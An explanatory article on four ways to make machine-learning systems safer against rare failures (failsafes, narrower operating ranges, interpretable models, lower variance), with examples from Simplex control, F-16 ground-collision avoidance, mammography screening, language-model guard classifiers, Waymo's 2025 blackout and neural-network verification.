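# Four ways to make AI systems that fail on rare inputs safer: failsafes, narrower operating ranges, interpretable replacements and lower variance

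## The problem of rare failures and four proposed remedies

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Engineers call the result a model. Models now analyze medical scans, steer cars and help banks decide on loans. Many do well on nearly every input but badly on a few. When a bad result can injure or kill someone, whether the system is fit to use depends largely on those few inputs.

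Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers offer four broad remedies. They can add a failsafe that takes over in bad conditions, or keep the system out of difficult conditions. They can also replace a model that nobody can follow with one that people can read and check, or make the model's performance less variable, so that its worst results are closer to its usual ones.

### How a good average hides bad failures

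Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers accept very different error rates. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of engineers and computer scientists notes that a 5 percent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph. Standards for safety-critical software let engineers build subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since most misnamed photographs cause no harm, but the gap of more than seven orders of magnitude would remain large even after adjusting for that. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers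 worry about the worst case.

The habit begins in training. A learning algorithm measures the model's error on each example and adjusts the model to lower the mean:

mean loss = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here m is the number of examples, h(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and L is the loss, a number that typically grows with the size of the error. If one kind of case makes up one ten-thousandth of the examples, it gets one ten-thousandth of the weight in that mean, however much harm a mistake on it would do.

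Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explains why a low mean loss is too weak a goal when lives depend on the result. The loss measures how far an answer is from the truth, which may have little to do with harm. The training data may contain no examples from rare parts of the input space, and the model's behaviour there depends entirely on the learning method's assumptions. Losses also average out only over many uses. If a hospital will use a diagnostic model on a handful of patients, Varshney argues, its largest error matters more than its mean error.

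These problems arise even when the training examples resemble the inputs the model will later receive. Often the two differ, which researchers call distribution shift. In an example from *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a model learns to find pneumonia from chest X-rays that a hospital collected in summer, when few patients have the disease, and then reads scans taken in winter, when many do.

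### Four panels and the strategies in them

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews a list of open problems drawn up by AI2050, a philanthropic programme. A figure in its supplement illustrates the problem of rare failures in four panels. Each panel shows a performance distribution, a curve that gives how likely each level of performance is over the inputs a system receives in use. A broken red line marks the minimum safe performance, and any result below that level counts as a critical failure. The part of the distribution to the left of the line is the unacceptable region, and its area is the probability of a critical failure. The inputs that produce these failures are also called the unacceptable region.

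In the first panel, most of the curve lies to the right of the line, and only its tail, the rare extreme end where performance is worst, crosses over. Leech and colleagues give two examples from this tail, an AI radiologist misdiagnosing an extremely difficult mammogram and a car driving on a slick and winding road. Either system may do very well on an ordinary scan or a dry motorway, and such cases account for nearly all of its average performance.

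The figure's caption uses "assurance" to mean trying to reduce the probability of critical failure to an acceptable level. Safety engineers usually also require grounds to believe that the probability is that low. These grounds are usually presented in a safety case, which Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe as a reasoned and documented argument that a system is safe for one application in one defined environment. UK regulation requires a safety case in nuclear energy.

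In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) uses an imagined ship to show why the grounds for a risk estimate matter as much as the estimate itself. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat. The risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result could be a disaster.

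The acceptable level of risk depends on the use. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, observe that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. Some regulators set the level by comparison. Dong and colleagues note that French railway law requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

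The other three panels show ways to shrink the unacceptable region. One adds a failsafe, in which a monitor decides during operation whether the model may act on an input, and a fallback (a simpler system, a person or a safe stop) handles the inputs the monitor holds back. Leech and colleagues suggest gating the AI with less advanced systems that fail in ways engineers understand well. A monitor can err by letting a dangerous input through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false alarm). Leech and colleagues acknowledge that their failsafe also turns away most of the situations in which the model's performance would have been low but acceptable. This reduces coverage, the share of inputs that the model itself handles. The failsafe also helps less if the same condition causes both the model and the monitor to fail, as fog might. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

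Leech and colleagues describe the next panel in two inconsistent ways. In the caption, it shows a system with a limited operating range, which people can understand better. The operating range, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions, stated in advance, in which a system may be used. In the text of the supplement, the same panel stands for replacing opaque models with interpretable ones. An opaque model, of which a large neural network is the standard example, has a decision rule that people cannot follow. People can read and check an interpretable model's actual decision rule, and Leech and colleagues hope that users can prove such a system safe.

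Leech and colleagues announce three approaches, but a reader can count four because simplicity and narrowness are separate properties. A neural network that drives only on dry motorways in daylight is narrow but still opaque, while a short list of readable rules for scoring a mammogram is simple but could apply to every patient. Leech and colleagues may have counted the two as one approach because they had in mind a single system that is both simple and narrow.

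The last panel shows a system whose performance varies less around its mean, so the tail of the distribution barely reaches the line or stops short of it. Leech and colleagues propose reducing variance by understanding models better or by making them more robust, for instance against inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. They add that this can be worthwhile even if average performance also drops.

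As Leech and colleagues acknowledge, the figure leaves out the cost of producing each system, which matters when choosing between them. A fallback may require paying a second radiologist, for example, and a robotaxi that stays off wet roads earns nothing when it rains. The curves are also schematic, so they don't show how far each remedy would move the tail of a real system.

### Older roots in safety engineering

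None of these ideas began with machine learning. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature of safety engineering and sorted them into four categories:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. An airship without hydrogen needs no apparatus to stop the hydrogen from igniting.
- Safety reserves are strength to spare, as in a bridge that can bear twice the largest load it will meet.
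- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working as intended. A dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep.
- Procedural safeguards lie outside the core design: audits, training, posted warnings.

Varshney applied the scheme to machine learning, and developed it further with Alemzadeh the same year. He classed interpretable models as inherently safe design, because a person who can read a model can find and remove quirks it learned from the data. For safety reserves, he pointed to training methods that guard against the worst case over a range of uncertain conditions. For safe fail, he pointed to the reject option, in which a model declines to answer and a person typically takes over. His procedural safeguards were careful interface design and open code and data.

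Mohseni and colleagues, whom Leech and colleagues cite, later reviewed about 300 papers and regrouped the techniques into three types: inherently safe design, better performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. They kept procedural safeguards as a fourth type, which covers designing how people and the system interact. The strategies correspond to the two schemes roughly as follows.

| Strategy | Engineering category | Machine-learning category |
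|---|---|---|
| Failsafe | Safe fail | Run-time error detection |
| Narrower operating range | Inherently safe design, with procedural safeguards to enforce it | Inherently safe design (environment specification) |
| Interpretable model | Inherently safe design | Inherently safe design (model transparency) |
| Lower performance variance | Safety reserves | Performance and robustness |

Narrowing the operating range is the hardest remedy to classify. Keeping a car off icy roads excludes a hazard, which is what Hansson means by inherently safe design, but the exclusion lasts only as long as people obey the rule or a machine enforces it. The sources also disagree about interpretable models. Mohseni and colleagues classify many tools that explain an opaque model after the fact as transparency. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not accept such explanations as inherently safe design, because they are not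 the rule the model actually uses to make predictions.

### Adding up the failures

The probability of a critical failure depends on the model and also on what the model meets. Sort the inputs into conditions, such as dry road, wet road and ice. Then:

P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c)

For each condition c, multiply how often it occurs by how often the model fails in it, and add up the products.

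Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a version of the sum over single inputs, which software engineers have long used. Each input x has a probability P(x), taken from the operational profile, which describes the inputs a system receives in use and how often it receives them. An input adds P(x) to the sum if the system fails on it and nothing otherwise. Grouping inputs into conditions gives the same total, because the contributions within a condition add up to the condition's frequency times the share of it on which the system fails.

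How often a weakness causes failures can matter far more than how many weaknesses there are. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years. By Zhao's rough arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many.

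A failure probability therefore applies to a model in a particular use. Zhao warns against inferring one from a benchmark score, because many benchmarks consist of curated, often difficult tasks that do not match any particular user's mix of inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a railway example. A system that detects people on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999 percent would miss at most one person in a million in the environment its designers expected, but that rate may not hold elsewhere. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence.

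Some systems, such as AI agents that act on their own through web pages and software tools, have no complete list of conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes agents' operational profile as open-ended, since an agent may meet pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed. The formula still holds for agents, but nobody can fill in all of its terms.

An example with invented numbers shows how unevenly failures can be split between ordinary and hard inputs. A model receives one million inputs, of which 990,000 are ordinary and 10,000 are hard. It fails critically on 1 in 100,000 of the ordinary inputs and 1 in 100 of the hard ones. The example counts every failure equally, so it leaves out severity, which the National Academies include in their definition of safety risk.

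| Inputs | Number | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,100 | about 110 |

The model succeeds on 99.989 percent of its inputs, and about nine in ten of its failures come from the hard 1 percent. Making it perfect on ordinary inputs would prevent only about 10 of its roughly 110 failures. A test on 10,000 ordinary inputs would find no failures about nine times in ten. If the hard inputs doubled to 20,000 in a bad winter while the total stayed at a million, the same model would be expected to fail about 210 times.

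The strategies change different parts of this sum. A narrower operating range removes hard inputs from it, and a failsafe passes them to something other than the model. Reducing variance is mainly meant to lower the rate of 1 in 100. An interpretable replacement is a different model, so its failure rates on ordinary and hard inputs could each be higher or lower than before.

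## The case for a failsafe that takes over in bad conditions

Advocates of failsafes argue that engineers can use a complex model without trusting it, as long as something simple and well understood can take over before harm occurs. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gave this argument its best-known form. Sha doubted the view, held by many engineers, that software becomes more robust when a system contains several differently written versions of the same function. According to Foo's slides summarising the article, reliability depends more on having one simple, reliable component that can keep the critical functions going than on how much the versions differ.

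A later paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program first, but allow it only to rearrange items, not to add, change or delete them. A checker then reads through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and a failure of the fast program causes at most a delay of known length.

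Sorting suits this method because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Software that steers an aircraft usually can't check whether a command is correct, but it can often work out whether the aircraft would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. Sha's design for control systems relies on that weaker test.

### The Simplex architecture

The design, called Simplex, began as a way to upgrade industrial software without stopping the factory. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe plants that kept outdated programs because one bad upgrade could halt production. For a demonstration, they had a personal computer balance an upright rod on a moving cart and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran. People could insert any bug they liked without making the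 balancing worse, and a better program could improve it.

Simplex has an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody can verify, and a baseline controller, which performs less well but which engineers can verify. A switching rule chooses between them many times a second. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a thesis that Sha supervised, sets out the cycle in roughly these steps:

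1. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, and software estimates the machine's current state from the readings.
2. Both controllers use that estimate to compute a command.
3. The switching rule checks whether the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe later if the advanced controller's command went ahead now.
4. If it could, the advanced command goes to the motors. Otherwise the baseline command does.

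The switching rule is the failsafe's monitor, and the baseline controller is its fallback. For the balancing rod, engineers calculated two limits on the rod's angle and the cart's position. The rod falls beyond the outer limit. The advanced controller may act only inside a tighter inner limit, which leaves the baseline controller enough room to recover.

The set of states from which the baseline controller can still recover is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the difference with a car heading for a wall. Two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, the car has not crashed, but no controller can save it. If the car travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it can stop within a distance d only if:

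v² / 2a ≤ d

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The switching rule must act earlier than that, because the car keeps moving until the next check. If the rule checks ten times a second, a car at steady speed travels 2 metres between checks, so the rule has to hand control to the failsafe before the car comes within 27 metres of the wall.

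The safety argument is by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. In each cycle, either the advanced command leaves it in a recoverable state, or the baseline controller takes over and keeps it in one. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable set. This holds for any advanced controller, including a neural network, a person or a buggy program. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verification gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they update that controller.

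The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. According to Sha, its normal flight controller is new and complex, and its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which pilots had flown with for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states where the second controller can stabilise it.

The induction also assumes that the baseline controller works, that the physical model matches the real machine closely enough, and that the sensors report the state correctly. Crenshaw acknowledges that Simplex could not have kept the rod upright if a sensor had been faulty. She adds that the architecture is useless for tasks that engineers cannot split into a minimal safe function and a more desirable one. Driving can be split this way because a car can nearly always brake, but it is less obvious what the simple, safe version of reading a mammogram would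 be.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Hobbs and colleagues use the term run-time assurance for the wider class of systems that watch a controller and override it when necessary. One of these, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It is meant to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which they do when they black out, lose track of which way is up, or fixate on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

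The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot takes over at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the ground is no longer a threat. The designers chose this single manoeuvre instead of having the system calculate the best escape each time, partly because they could verify it in advance and partly because pilots already knew it from training.

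In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the instructor, in another aircraft, was shouting for the third time for the student to recover when Auto GCAS took over. It levelled the wings and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

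Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Parts of its account date from about 2019, so the true numbers may be higher. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS...* (2026) reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

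The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* makes a stronger claim, that the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths. Confirming that figure would require counting the equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, as well as the rescues. The record of rescues is still good evidence that a simple monitor and a simple fallback can rescue a controller nobody can verify, although the controller here is a human pilot rather than a machine-learning model.

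The designers worried at least as much about unnecessary rescues as about missed ones. Hobbs and colleagues rank preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out when a rescue stops being a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an alert pilot would already have acted by the time less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery without scraping the ground. For some other machines, missed activations matter more than false ones. A lift door that reopens for no reason annoys people, but one that fails to detect a person can injure them.

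### Declining to answer

A monitor for a model that reads scans can estimate how likely the model is to be wrong about each scan. This is the reject option, which Varshney classed as a form of safe fail. The monitor cannot check whether the model is still recoverable, because the model does not move through a series of states.

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral cost d, and let p be the probability that the model's preferred answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and referring costs d. The model should therefore answer only if:

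p ≥ 1 − d

If a wrong answer is a thousand times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when it is at least 99.9 percent likely to be right. This rule is optimal when it uses the true probability, but a neural network supplies only an estimate, which may be least accurate on the strange inputs that matter most.

Later researchers call this selective prediction and describe it with two quantities. Let g(x) be 1 if the model answers input x and 0 if it declines, and let E stand for the average over the inputs the system receives. With h and L as before, for the model's answer and its loss:

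coverage = E[g(x)]

error on accepted inputs = E[L(h(x), y) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the second line gives the share of accepted inputs that the model gets wrong. A stricter threshold usually lowers this error, but it also lowers coverage. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built a method that chooses a threshold and guarantees a limit on the error with a stated confidence. On ImageNet, they could guarantee with 99.9 percent confidence that the model's top five guesses would miss the right label for at most 2 percent of the images it accepted. The model had to decline about 40 percent of the images to meet that limit. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

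Neither quantity includes what happens to the inputs the model declines. For the whole system:

P(failure) = coverage × (model's failure rate on accepted inputs) + (1 − coverage) × (fallback's failure rate on diverted inputs)

Papers on selective prediction often report only the first term and leave whoever deploys the model to find a good enough fallback for the second.

### Referring mammograms to radiologists

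In breast screening, radiologists are a natural fallback for a model because they already read the mammograms. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and nearly all the images show no cancer. If a model could decide the clear cases, radiologists could spend their time on the rest.

Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*. Their model estimated how likely each examination was to show cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. Using 41,469 past examinations from the Dutch screening programme, they simulated a rule under which the model decided alone when it was confident and left the rest to two radiologists. The model would have decided 38 percent of the examinations, with almost no change in the number of cancers found or women called back for more tests. It was also better at telling cancer from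 normal tissue when it was confident, scoring 0.96 on the confident cases and 0.87 on the uncertain ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

In live screening, clinics have generally given the AI less authority. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites. The software labelled examinations that it classified as normal with high confidence, but radiologists still made the decision. If a radiologist marked an examination as normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back a similar share of women. The radiologists chose when to use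 the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not remove.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that AI-supported screening reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, while radiologists found 29 percent more cancers.

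A screening method can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so researchers also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference was small enough to be chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not worse.

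MASAI therefore supports using a model to decide how much human attention each case gets. It does not test a model that clears women with no human reader, as in the Dutch simulation. In the Swedish design, a radiologist read even the cases the AI scored as low risk and could catch its mistakes.

### Classifiers that guard language models

Companies that run language models also use failsafes. Here the critical failure is usually an answer that would help someone cause serious harm, for example by building a biological weapon. A separate model, called a guard classifier, checks the user's request, the answer, or both, and stops the exchange if it classifies the content as dangerous.

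Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, describe one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer as the main model writes it, so it can cut the answer off partway through. In a test on real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and running them took about 24 percent more computing.

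*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute and refuses fewer requests. A lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The paper reports that the system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. At that rate, a service with a hundred million exchanges a day would still refuse 50,000 requests, many of them probably harmless.

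A refusal message, the equivalent of a safe stop, usually replaces a blocked answer. Some companies offer a working fallback instead. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it let users continue conversations that the classifiers had interrupted with an older model, Sonnet 4, which the company considered less able to help with weapons. As in Simplex, a less capable system takes over when the monitor fires. But Sonnet 4 is itself an opaque model, and Anthropic considered it safer because it could do less, not because engineers had verified it as they have Sha's baseline controller.

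A refusal also does more harm in some conversations than in others. A student with a question about viruses can look elsewhere, but a parent asking how to help a child who has just swallowed poison may lose critical time.

### A failsafe in the worked example

The hypothetical model from the first section handles a million inputs, of which 10,000 are hard, and fails critically about 110 times. Suppose engineers add a monitor that stops 90 percent of the hard inputs and, by mistake, 2 percent of the ordinary ones. Everything it stops goes to a fallback that fails on one input in 10,000.

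| Inputs | Number | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left to the model | 970,200 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.7 |
| Hard, left to the model | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Diverted to the fallback | 28,800 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 44,000 | about 23 |

The failsafe prevents almost four in five failures and diverts only 2.9 percent of inputs. Its advocates like it mainly because it doesn't require anyone to improve the model or even understand why it fails.

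The table assumes that the monitor catches the same share of hard inputs whether or not the model would fail on them. That may be optimistic. If the monitor still stops 9,000 hard inputs but misses half of the 100 or so on which the model would fail, 50 failures get through instead of 10, and the total rises to about 63. An operator who looked only at the number of diversions would not notice, because that number stays the same.

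### The price of false alarms and bad fallbacks

Under the original assumptions, the model would have failed on only about 90 of the 28,800 diverted inputs, so the fallback handles roughly 320 inputs for each model failure it prevents. If the fallback is a radiologist or a remote operator, someone has to pay that person to handle all 320. Leech and colleagues acknowledged this cost of their own failsafe.

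False alarms can also cause failures. In the example, the fallback is much better than the model on hard inputs but ten times worse on ordinary ones. On the 19,800 ordinary inputs that the monitor stops by mistake, the fallback fails about twice, while the model would have failed about 0.2 times. The failsafe still prevents more failures than it causes, but only because the fallback fails less than once in 320 inputs. If the monitor misses half of the dangerous inputs, the fallback has to fail less than about once in 570 inputs for the failsafe to help.

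Even a well-designed fallback can be dangerous if it activates at the wrong moment. The sudden climb that Auto GCAS uses to avoid hitting the ground could kill a pilot who is refuelling behind a tanker, so its requirements forbid it to activate during refuelling or landing. The system also checks its own instruments before it acts. Hobbs and colleagues note that a failed navigation unit could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

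### The San Francisco blackout

A fallback can also run out of capacity. This happened to the robotaxi company Waymo on December 20, 2025, when a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless cars there. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, as the law requires of people. But the car sometimes first sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker sends advice but does not drive the car, and the car's software then typically proceeds.

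According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, which came in faster than the workers could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. People posted videos of Waymo cars standing at blocked intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Tow-truck operators told reporters they had spent hours removing cars.

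The mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that the cars were blocking some emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take the cars off the road. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Before Waymo published its account, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote workers because the blackout had also knocked out mobile networks. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raised that possibility and two others, and called all three speculation. The cars' software might have rejected the advice it received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity. Waymo's later explanation best fits the last possibility, although it does not exclude lost connections. The company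 did not publish how many requests it received or how many cars stalled, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the fallback failed.

A fallback that is adequate on average can still be overwhelmed. In the worked example, the monitor diverts 2.9 percent of inputs in normal conditions. If a blackout made every input hard for an hour, it would divert 90 percent, about 31 times as many. A company that had hired staff for the average would have far too few, and one that hired enough for such an hour would have to pay most of them to wait the rest of the year. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that the event was foreseeable: "California loses power all the time."

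Stopping the car was also less safe than it seemed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that run-time monitors have mostly dealt with the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A car stopped with its hazard lights on can pass all of these checks while blocking an ambulance. Smith has argued for years that the engineering standard for automated driving should set minimum requirements for an acceptable stop. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not belong in the standard's category for cars that can reach safety without human help.

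Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. Its remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company also promised better emergency planning, but the main technical change leaves more of the decisions to the model. That shortens the queue but also makes safety at dark intersections depend more on the model being right.

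## The case for narrowing the operating range

A robotaxi company can also avoid trouble at dark intersections by not driving during power cuts. Waymo suspended its service during a power cut in San Francisco, but only after its cars had stalled and the mayor had called the company. Advocates of a narrower operating range want engineers to set such limits in advance.

According to Frueh, George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said that safety engineers restrict a system's domain to make it safe enough, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works in every environment.

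Engineers restrict the domain because each type of condition multiplies the number of combinations to test. Suppose a car may meet five kinds of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and four bands of speed. That makes 240 combinations, so 100,000 hours of test driving, spread evenly, would give each about 417 hours. If the company allows only one kind of road, two kinds of weather, daylight and two speed bands, four combinations remain and each gets 25,000 hours.

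Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the resulting safety claim as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A(i) means that input i satisfies the stated assumptions about the operating range. M(i) is the system's output, and G is the guarantee, for example that the system detects any pedestrian within a certain distance. Burton doesn't expect anyone to prove this for every input to a realistic system, so he also gives a weaker version:

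P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

If engineers cannot argue convincingly that the system reaches AC, the lowest acceptable probability, Burton expects they will often have to restrict the system further. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* gives developers of autonomous vehicles similar advice.

### What an operating range contains

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a driving system's operating range can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. The online entry *operational design domain*, based on the vocabulary standard ISO 14812, gives the example of a system that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

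"Slow" and "fair" need numbers before a car or an inspector can check them. With invented thresholds, a specification might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Access-controlled freeways with clear lane markings | City streets, roadworks |
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | Anything faster |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, visibility above 300 m | Heavy rain, fog, snow, ice |
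| Light | Daylight | Dusk and night |

No such list can mention everything. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes how OpenODD, a standard for writing machine-readable operating ranges, handles conditions that a list omits. Its restrictive mode excludes them from the range, and its permissive mode includes them. The table above doesn't mention smoke, so a car would have to stay off a smoky freeway in restrictive mode but could use it in permissive mode.

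Regulators increasingly ask for descriptions of a system's operating range. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft requires manufacturers to describe the range's geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

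*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes how EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning component inside it. EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, with no critical gaps, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). This is hard to do when many parameters vary at once.

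People set an operating range before use and define it by conditions such as weather, while a failsafe's monitor checks each input as it arrives. If a self-driving car's range excludes fog, it excludes every foggy road, including those the model would have handled well, and it still allows clear roads on which the model would fail. The car also has to detect fog, and fog detectors make errors. But it is usually easier to tell whether a road is foggy than whether a model is about to be wrong, and a company can enforce limits on location and time of day with only a map and a clock.

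An operating range also doesn't specify how the system must behave inside it, as *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) points out. The paper proposes 21 skills that an automated vehicle should demonstrate on highways, in cities and at hubs.

### Proofs about small networks

If a model takes only a few numbers as input, each within known limits, a computer can sometimes check every possible case. Researchers have studied this most closely on an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid other aircraft.

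The original design looked up its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposed replacement, 45 neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Its output is a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, take the operating limits from the ranges used in training. For instance, the other aircraft is at most 60,760 feet away, and the system's own aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second.

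The neurons are ReLUs, which add up their weighted inputs and pass on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once a checker knows which neurons have positive sums, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. In principle, 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns of positive and non-positive sums, but limits on the inputs rule most of them out. For example, if a neuron computes a − b, and a and b can each be anything from 0 to 5, the sum may or may not be positive, so the checker has to consider both cases. If a lies between 3 and 5 and b between 0 and 2, the sum is always positive, so the checker has to consider only that case.

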